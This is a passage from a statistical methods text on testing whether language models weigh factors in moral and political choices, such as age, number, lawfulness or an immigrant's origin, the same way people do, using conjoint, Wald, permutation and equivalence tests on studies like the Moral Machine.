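Agreement of 75 per cent implies a swap rate τ of about 0.15. Swapped answers count against the true effect, so the average measured effect is the true effect multiplied by 1 − 2τ, or about 0.7. Dividing the measured effect by this factor recovers the true one. This is the lapse model from the discussion of model fit, with a lapse rate of 2τ because a random answer still matches the preferred option half the time.

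The correction could greatly change comparisons with the Moral Machine. If its visitors would give the same answer to a repeated question 75 per cent of the time, their preference of 0.6 for saving humans over pets would become about 0.85, close to GPT-4o's 0.9. But choosing between a human and a pet is probably easier than choosing between two housing developments, one of the topics in the repeated studies, so visitors may have been more consistent and the true correction smaller.

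Clayton and colleagues found little sign that inattention explains the inconsistency. The more likely cause is that weighing many features at once is hard. They had already removed people who failed an attention check, and people answered simpler questions more consistently. In a survey repeated after a week, people gave the same answer to 79.5 per cent of conjoint choices and to between 87 and 97 per cent of ordinary questions on the same topics.

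Correcting the human figures can move them closer to one model's and further from another's. Suppose people in the running example swap 10 per cent of their answers. Their corrected effects are 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19. The amplified model's distance from people falls from 0.29 to 0.17, but the original model's shortfall on age grows from 0.15 to 0.20, because people care more about age than their raw answers suggested.

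The correction assumes that errors are equally common in easy and hard choices. Clayton and colleagues found that repeat agreement hardly varied with the features on offer, except in extreme and artificial cases. A logit instead assumes that people waver mainly when the options are close. If each person answered the running example's scenarios with the probabilities in the table, repeated answers would agree 63 per cent of the time, and the correction would raise the effect of number from 0.42 to 0.83. The right figure without noise would be 0.75. The most one-sided scenario offers a check. With an error rate of 15 per cent, no more than 85 per cent of people could choose the same option, yet 88 per cent save group A when all three factors favour it, so the error rate in that scenario must be lower.

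### Disagreement between people

Human averages can also be moderate when every person follows a strict rule. If 71 per cent of people always save the larger group and 29 per cent never do, the average effect of number is 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42, the same as in the running example. A logit fitted to all their answers together, with number as the only factor, would give it a weight of about 0.90, as if each person were only moderately inclined towards the larger group.

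Asking each person the same scenario twice can distinguish these situations. People with fixed but opposing rules would always repeat their earlier answers, while people who all wavered in the way just described would repeat them 63 per cent of the time. Most human datasets, including the one from the Moral Machine, have too few answers per person to show this difference without a model of how individuals vary. A human study designed for comparison with language models should therefore repeat at least one scenario for each person.

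People probably also differ in how consistent they are. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes the view that much of the apparent variety in consumers' weights comes from some choosing more randomly than others, which scales all of a person's weights up or down together. Hess and Train (2017) point out that a mixed logit already allows for this if it lets every pair of weights be correlated, but the correlations can also have other causes. Someone with high weights on both number and age may be unusually consistent, or may care more about both.

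A language model that has learned what most people think could give nearly the same answer every time, even to a question that divides people. Hung and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to collapse varied opinions into the most common one, and suggest that this is why their simulated respondents matched overall preferences better than individual choices. In the running example, a model that always gave the majority's answer, and chose at random when people were evenly split, would have average effects of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. It would be 0.35 away from people, further than the amplified model, despite never contradicting the majority. It would also appear to give age and the law equal weight, although people give age more.

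### Whether decisiveness is a moral difference

One view is that decisiveness has nothing to do with values. Lowering a model's temperature makes its answers more decisive but does not seem to change its priorities. Survey researchers treat the scale of human choices similarly. *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states*, for example, interprets a falling scale towards the end of a questionnaire as fatigue, which does not imply a change in the respondent's moral principles. On this view, a fair comparison removes differences in scale and then compares only priorities.

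The opposing view starts from what happens to the people affected. In the running example, suppose group A is larger and younger, and group B's only advantage is that it was crossing lawfully. In 1,000 such cases, people would save group B about 230 times and the amplified model about 27 times. The model has the same priorities as people, but its choices take away most of group B's chance of rescue. Someone who thinks everybody at risk deserves some chance would consider this a serious moral difference. Many people seem to value such chances, since *Who Gets the Kidney?* found that they chose a coin toss between patients much more often than models did.

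Decisiveness can also reflect conviction. A person who thinks the number of people affected matters enormously will answer more consistently than one who thinks it matters a little, and a logit model cannot separate stronger conviction from less noise. Some hesitation may also be appropriate. A doctor who agonises over a case and decides it differently on different days may understand it better than one who applies a formula without hesitation.

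The source of the decisiveness matters for choosing between these views. If the model's extra decisiveness disappears when the temperature rises, or when people answer more carefully, it is poor evidence about values. It is harder to dismiss as noise if the model remains much more decisive than attentive individuals who each answer the same scenarios repeatedly. Either way, it affects outcomes, because a deployed system chooses at whatever settings its developers gave it. A hospital could therefore be right to reject the amplified model as too rigid, but it would be wrong to say that the model gives too much weight to numbers and too little to the law.

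## Testing whether model and human weights differ

In the running example, age has an average effect of 0.23 for people and 0.08 for the model. A real study would estimate both figures from a limited number of answers, so part of the gap could be due to chance. The usual null hypothesis is that the two weights are equal. Before testing it, the researcher has to decide which human weight the model should match, and whether to compare average effects, utility weights or ratios, since these can lead to different conclusions from the same answers.

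### Choosing the human benchmark

In the 2026 study, Takemoto compared every model with a single set of nine average effects, calculated from answers to the whole Moral Machine. Most of the answers came from Western countries, and Takemoto acknowledges that a regional benchmark might give different results. Rejecting equality with this benchmark shows that a model differs from the average of Moral Machine's visitors. A company that wants to use the model in Japan would learn more by comparing it with Japanese answers.

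Country-level benchmarks have to be on the same scale as the model's average effects, and the rescaled scores on the Moral Machine's public portal are not. Ng and Kasneci report that Japan's portal score of 0.00 for sparing more lives corresponds to an average effect of 0.374. A model with an average effect of 0.40 would therefore be very close to Japan, but comparing it with the portal score would make the two seem far apart.

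The portal scores also depend on which countries are included. The portal ranks 117 countries, while the published dataset has 130. When Ng and Kasneci rescaled the age effects using all 130, the scores of the countries they studied changed by up to 0.12. Two small territories, Guernsey and Réunion, had the highest effects, and excluding them restored the portal's scores. The order of the countries did not change, so the scores are suitable for comparing rankings, but testing whether two weights are the same size requires the original effects.

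An average over several countries also depends on how each country is weighted. In their study of personas, Kim and colleagues built Eastern and Western benchmarks by weighting each country by its number of responses, so the countries with the most participants count most. Weighting by population would give a different benchmark, and possibly a different conclusion.

A researcher can run a simple test with just a published effect and its standard error, if both studies define the effect in the same way. With the raw answers, the researcher can also match the mix of scenarios, reweight the respondents and account for repeated answers from the same person. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* pools its 132 human respondents into a single "survey respondent" to compare them with its 22 models. This puts people and models in the same format, but another 132 people would have given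 somewhat different averages, and the test still has to allow for that.

### Testing one factor

Suppose each average effect in the running example has a standard error of 0.02 for people and 0.015 for the model. If the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.02² + 0.015²) = 0.025.

Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a z-statistic. Values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5 per cent level.

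| Factor | People | Model | People minus model | z | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.42 | 0.83 | −0.41 | −16.4 | −0.46 to −0.36 |
| Age | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 6.0 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Law | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.4 | −0.04 to 0.06 |

The effects of number and age clearly differ between the model and humans. There is no evidence that the effect of the law differs, but this does not show that the effects are equal.

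These standard errors cover only the chance variation in this study's answers. If the model's age effect typically varies by 0.04 between reasonable wordings and the study used just one, the standard error for a claim about reasonable wordings in general rises to 0.047. The z-statistic for age then falls to 3.2, so the difference would still be clear.

### An immigration study without a test of the difference

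Researchers often fit one regression to people and another to a model, then compare which coefficients are significant. Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, did this with a survey by Hainmueller and Hopkins in which people chose between imaginary immigrants. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 10,000 pairs of applicants described by the same nine factors, and fitted the same conditional logit separately to the answers from people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They did not test whether the coefficients differed, but they published the standard errors, so the z-statistics are easy to calculate. This table shows some of the coefficients for country of origin, relative to India:

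| Country of origin | People | GPT-3.5 | z for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.10 (p = 0.27) | 0.28 (p < 0.01) | 1.3 |
| Somalia | −0.28 (p < 0.01) | −0.18 (p = 0.07) | 0.7 |
| Sudan | −0.32 (p < 0.01) | −0.07 (p = 0.50) | 1.9 |
| Iraq | −0.63 (p < 0.01) | −0.09 (p = 0.37) | 4.0 |

In every row, the coefficient is significant for one respondent and not for the other, but the difference between them is significant only for Iraq. Two similar estimates can easily fall on opposite sides of the 5 per cent threshold. Mao and Zhao conclude that people were biased against applicants from Sudan, Somalia and Iraq and that the language models were not. For GPT-3.5, there is clear evidence of a difference from people only for Iraq. The conclusion is much better supported for GPT-4, whose coefficients for the three countries were all positive and significantly different from people's.

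These are raw utility weights, so differences in decisiveness affect the comparison. For example, a college degree had a weight of 0.92 for people, 2.22 for GPT-3.5 and 2.41 for GPT-4. A change of sign is more informative because greater decisiveness cannot produce it. People favoured applicants fleeing persecution over those joining family (0.23), while GPT-3.5 slightly favoured those joining family (−0.13). The z-statistic for this difference is 4.2.

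Even this result may have arisen because GPT-3.5 gave claims of persecution less weight when many of them were implausible. The human survey allowed such claims only from countries where they were plausible, but one of Mao and Zhao's published prompts describes a German fleeing persecution. Restricting both datasets to the countries from which the human survey allowed these claims would test this explanation.

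Mao and Zhao also convert the coefficients into probabilities. They report that being a doctor rather than a janitor raises the probability of selection by about 35 percentage points for people, 75 for GPT-3.5 and 87 for GPT-4. These figures match a choice between two otherwise identical applicants. Average effects are usually smaller because they also include pairs in which other factors largely determine the choice, so the two kinds of estimate are not comparable.

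### One regression for people and the model

With the raw answers from both, a single regression can estimate every difference at once:

Y = a + b₁ × number + b₂ × age + b₃ × law + M × (c + d₁ × number + d₂ × age + d₃ × law) + error,

where M is 1 for the model's answers and 0 for people's. Each d is an interaction between a factor and the source of the answer. In the running example, d₂ is −0.15, which means that the effect of age is 0.15 smaller for the model.

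Standard errors should be clustered by person and by scenario, because some people judged several scenarios and some scenarios have several answers. Each conversation with the model should have its own identity number. If all the model's answers shared one number, as if the model were one more person, then with clustering by person alone its errors would cancel out exactly within that cluster, and the software would treat the model's weights as perfectly known. The standard error of the age difference would then be 0.02 instead of 0.025.

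Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used interactions of this kind to compare five models with 867 people from two earlier samples. Respondents read about a physician who learns that a colleague has billed an insurer for services patients never received. The physician either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Respondents rated the physician's motives and moral character from 1 to 6.

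People who thought the physician wanted to harm the colleague gave lower ratings for character, with a coefficient of about −0.14 per point. This link was weaker in most of the models, with coefficients between −0.07 and 0.01. The interaction was significant for four of the five models. The p-value for the fifth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 0.051, which is too close to the 0.05 threshold to justify treating it differently from the others.

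These coefficients are not factor weights, because the researchers did not assign the motives. Each respondent rated the motives and the character in the same response, so either rating could have influenced the other. The physician's decision is closer to a normal factor because the researchers set it. Reporting the fraud instead of keeping quiet raised the average character rating by 1.23 points in the smaller human sample and by 0.62 to 2.61 points in the models. It also raised every model's rating of the physician's eagerness to help others by 0.65 to 3.52 points but did not change people's ratings of that motive, a difference that the character ratings alone would not show.

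### Testing all the factors together

A joint Wald test checks the hypothesis that every weight is the same for people and the model. If d is the list of differences and V contains their variances and covariances, the statistic is

W = d′V⁻¹d.

When the estimates are independent, W is the sum of the squared z-statistics. In the running example, it is about 305, far above the 5 per cent threshold of 7.81 for three factors.

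The joint test is more useful when there are several modest differences. Three factors with z-statistics of 1.7 give a W of 8.7, which is significant even though none is significant by itself. But the joint test can miss a difference in a single factor. If one of nine factors has a z-statistic of 2.5 and the others contribute about 1 each to the sum, W is about 14, below the threshold of 16.9. A claim about a particular factor therefore needs its own test.

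*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology (2025)* uses a similar method, the Chow test, to study how ratings of moral scenarios change when the researchers reword them. One regression fits people and language models together, and another gives each group its own slope. If the second fits significantly better, the groups responded differently to the new wording. The standard Chow test assumes the errors have the same variance in both groups, which is doubtful when comparing people with language models. A Wald test with robust standard errors does not need that assumption.

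### Bootstrap and permutation tests

To bootstrap the difference, the researcher draws people at random with replacement, keeping each person's answers together, and draws the model's scenarios in the same way. If people and the model judged the same scenarios, each draw of scenarios has to apply to both. The researcher recalculates the difference for each of several thousand draws, and the middle 95 per cent of the results form an interval. Drawing individual answers instead would separate related answers and usually make the interval too narrow.

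A permutation test instead estimates how large the difference would be if the source of the answers made no difference. The researcher shuffles the labels "person" and "model", recalculates the difference and repeats this many times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles).

With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002.

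Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, notes that in a conjoint study, where each respondent makes several choices, shuffling the labels should keep all of a respondent's choices together. If the study pairs each person with a persona that judged the same scenarios, the researcher can easily do this by swapping their complete sets of answers. If there are no personas, but each scenario has one answer from the model and one from a person who answered only that scenario, the researcher can swap the two answers within each scenario.

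Shuffling assumes that people and the model answer alike in every way, not just that they give one factor the same weight. A model that weighs the law as people do but is much more decisive would break this assumption. Dividing the difference in weights by its standard error in every shuffle usually keeps the test approximately valid for a single weight.

### Correcting for many factors

If a model has the same nine weights as people, and the nine tests are independent, there is a 37 per cent chance that at least one test will be significant at the 5 per cent level. Several corrections can reduce this chance. Suppose the nine p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007, 0.012, 0.020, 0.030, 0.045, 0.50 and 0.80.

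| Correction | Rule | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| None | Compare every p-value with 0.05 | 7 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/9, and accept the k smallest | 6 |
| Holm | Compare the smallest with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8 and so on, stopping at the first failure | 3 |
| Bonferroni | Compare every p-value with 0.05/9 | 2 |

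The Bonferroni and Holm corrections limit the chance of even one false positive. Holm never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni, so Bonferroni has little advantage except simplicity. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false positives among the differences it finds, which suits a first search through many factors.

The researcher also has to decide which tests to correct together. In their study of irrelevant emotional passages, Shaw and colleagues applied Holm's correction within each table of results. Wu and Dreher applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across the four motives, separately for each model. Correcting within each model is enough for a claim about one model, but a claim that at least one of the five models differs from people should correct for all 20 tests.

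### Showing that two weights are close

A small z-statistic can mean that two weights are nearly equal or that the study is too small to tell them apart. An equivalence test can distinguish between these two cases. The researcher chooses a bound, the largest difference that would still be unimportant, then tests whether the true difference could be as large as the bound in either direction. Rejecting both possibilities at the 5 per cent level shows that the difference is smaller than the bound. This gives the same result as checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the bounds.

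With a bound of 0.05, the two statistics for the law in the running example are

(0.01 + 0.05)/0.025 = 2.4 and (0.05 − 0.01)/0.025 = 1.6.

Both test statistics have to exceed 1.645 to show equivalence, and the second falls just short. The 90 per cent interval runs from −0.03 to just over 0.05. The study has therefore shown neither that the law affects people and the model differently nor that its effects on them are equal to within 0.05.

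Even if the effects were identical, this study would have only a 28 per cent chance of passing the equivalence test. Unlimited answers from the model would raise that chance to about 61 per cent, because the human standard error of 0.02 would remain. Reaching 80 per cent would require a standard error of 0.017 for the difference, so the researcher would need to collect more human answers or have people and the model judge the same scenarios. If sharing scenarios gave the two estimates a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference would fall from 0.025 to 0.018.

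The equivalence bound should depend on the factor. A bound of 0.05 is strict for sparing humans over pets, where people's effect is about 0.6. It is far too generous for keeping the car on course, where people's effect is 0.06, because a model with an effect of 0.02 could pass. Researchers should choose the bounds before seeing the results. They can claim that all nine weights are equivalent only if the model passes all nine tests, so they don't need to correct for multiple testing.

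Wu and Dreher used an equivalence test to examine how a change in the prompt affected the models' ratings. In one human sample, the story was about a recent event in the respondent's own team, while in the other, respondents had heard about it some time afterwards. The second sample rated duty as a motive 0.34 points lower. Wu and Dreher gave the models both versions, with personas to match each sample, and the models' ratings differed by no more than 0.07 points. With a bound of 0.20, the change was equivalent to zero for all five models. This is good evidence that the models hardly responded to the difference between the versions. The difference between the human samples does not show that people respond to the wording, because the samples also differed in age and recruitment.

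### Why cheap model answers can mislead

A model and a human average are very unlikely to be exactly equal, so a study with enough answers can nearly always reject equality, even when the difference is so small that few people would care about it. For example, if the effects of the law had standard errors of 0.001 for both people and the model, a difference of 0.01 would have a z-statistic of about 7.

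A worse mistake is to treat the human average as exact. Suppose the human standard error is still 0.02, but the researcher collects so many model answers that the model's standard error falls to 0.001. The z-statistic for the law is then 10 if the researcher ignores the human standard error, but only 0.5 if they include it.

Wu and Dreher had more responses from each model than from people, so they repeatedly subsampled the model's responses to match the human sample size and reran the interaction test. The difference between models and people in how suspected hostility related to character remained significant in over 99 per cent of these subsamples for DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, 75 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 59 per cent for GPT-4o. This is a useful check that the results do not depend on the extra responses, but the percentages mostly reflect the test's power at that sample size.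 An interval for the difference is a better measure of how much the models depart from people.

### The Euclidean distance

Many studies combine all the differences into the Euclidean distance, D, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. In the running example, D is about 0.44. Number accounts for nearly 90 per cent of the squared distance, so the differences in age and the law have little effect on D. Squaring also removes the direction of the differences. People's effect of number is 0.42 and the model's is 0.83, but a model with an effect of 0.01 and the same other effects would have the same D. Takemoto acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether a smaller distance means better moral judgement in practice.

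In their study of personas, Kim and colleagues reported that, without a persona, the distance from people was 0.85 for GPT-4o, 1.02 for GPT-3.5 and 1.23 for Llama 2. Random answers would give a distance slightly above 1, so GPT-3.5 was no closer to people than random answers, and Llama 2 was further away. Some of Llama 2's effects must therefore have been opposite to people's or much too strong.

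Kim and colleagues gave no intervals for these distances, which makes close comparisons hard to interpret. Across 14 personas, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 were each the closest model to the matching human group seven times. For the persona with a PhD, GPT-3.5 was closest, with a distance of 0.867 versus 0.884. Each model judged 10,000 scenarios per persona. If about 1,700 of them tested each character factor, each distance would have a standard error of around 0.02, so the difference of 0.017 could easily be due to chance.

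As in Takemoto's study, random error also makes estimated distances too large, because a distance cannot be negative and the errors do not cancel out. For example, if a model has exactly the same nine weights as people and each estimated difference has a standard error of 0.05, the expected estimate of the distance is about 0.15, although the true distance is zero.

A bootstrap does not correct this, because resampling adds more sampling error to estimates that already contain some. If the observed distance is 0.15, the resampled distances will average about 0.21. They are also almost never zero, so the usual percentile interval will exclude zero even when the model and people have identical weights.

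Hung's remedy is to shuffle the group labels, recalculate the distance after each shuffle, and compare the observed distance with the shuffled ones. Subtracting the average shuffled distance from the observed distance gives an excess, which Hung treats as a description rather than an unbiased estimate of the true distance. Hung developed the method for the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The same reasoning applies to the Euclidean distance between two sets of weights.

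For weights, the joint Wald test already provides a test of equality, and it can also supply a cautious interval. The researcher finds every set of true differences that the joint test would not reject, and reports the smallest and largest distances among them. If the estimated differences are independent and have the same standard error s, the interval is

D ± s√c,

where c is the threshold of the joint test and the lower limit is never below zero. In the running example, this gives 0.44 ± 0.07, or 0.37 to 0.51. For the model with the same nine weights as people and an observed distance of 0.15, it gives 0 to 0.36, which correctly includes zero. A study that reports a distance should also list the separate differences with their signs.

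Correlations have the opposite weakness, because they ignore effect sizes. In Wu and Dreher's study, Llama 3.1 8B's average character ratings correlated at 0.92 with people's across the physician's four decisions, but the model rated keeping quiet (4.09) and going to a newspaper (4.08) almost the same.

### Sign, size and significance in six political studies

Hung and colleagues repeated six political studies with five models in September 2026, and their results show how much the conclusion can depend on the test. The studies included 13 experimental set-ups on climate migration, climate agreements, immigration, housing and political candidates. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Llama. Each model took on the demographic profile of each human respondent and judged the same pairs of options, usually at a temperature of 0.5.

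| What they compared | Standard for a match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often respondents chose options with each level | Small distance and a correlation above 0.7 | Every model passed in all 13 set-ups |
| Sign of the average effects | The same for more than 70% of levels | Usually passed or came close |
| Size of the average effects | Typical difference below 0.05 | Often failed |
| Model's effects inside the human 95% intervals | More than 70% of levels | Rarely passed |
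| Individual choices | Accuracy score above 0.7 | Never passed where they could test it |

The typical difference is the root mean squared difference, which is the Euclidean distance divided by the square root of the number of effects. Hung and colleagues chose 0.05 because it was the median average effect in an earlier review of conjoint studies. In the climate agreements study, the models' effects had the same signs as people's but often differed greatly in size. In the immigration study, which Mao and Zhao also used, the models' effects correlated strongly with people's and mostly had the same sign, but no model met the standard for size.

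None of these standards directly tests whether the weights differ. Agreement on sign would occur half the time if the signs were random, and it means little for effects close to zero. The typical difference includes random error. If the human and model estimates each had a standard error of 0.035, a model with exactly the same weights as people would have an expected difference of about 0.05 and could fail. Checking whether the model's effects fall inside the human intervals ignores the error in the model's own estimates. Still, if two equally precise studies estimated the same effect, the second estimate would fall inside the first study's 95 per cent interval about 83 per cent of the time. Models rarely reach 70 per cent, which suggests that many of the differences in size are real.

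Hung and colleagues also compared the complete profiles that people and models chose, using a permutation test that moved all of a respondent's choices together. The test found a significant difference in 121 of 165 runs. The results depended partly on the amount of data per profile. In one study of political candidates, almost every chosen profile was unique, and the test found no significant difference for any of the five models at the usual temperature. In the climate agreements study, each observed profile appeared about 12 times on average, and the test found a significant difference for every model. Hung and colleagues warn that a non-significant result is not evidence of equivalence. In Hung's simulations with 1,000 profiles in each group, the same kind of test detected a slight shift in a single factor only 11 per cent of the time.

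Average effects often differed between models by more than their sampling error, while changing a model's temperature usually mattered much less. Two studies that use the same human data but different models could therefore reach different conclusions. The published results may also have been in the models' training data. That should have brought the models' answers closer to people's, so it cannot easily explain why their effect sizes were so often wrong.
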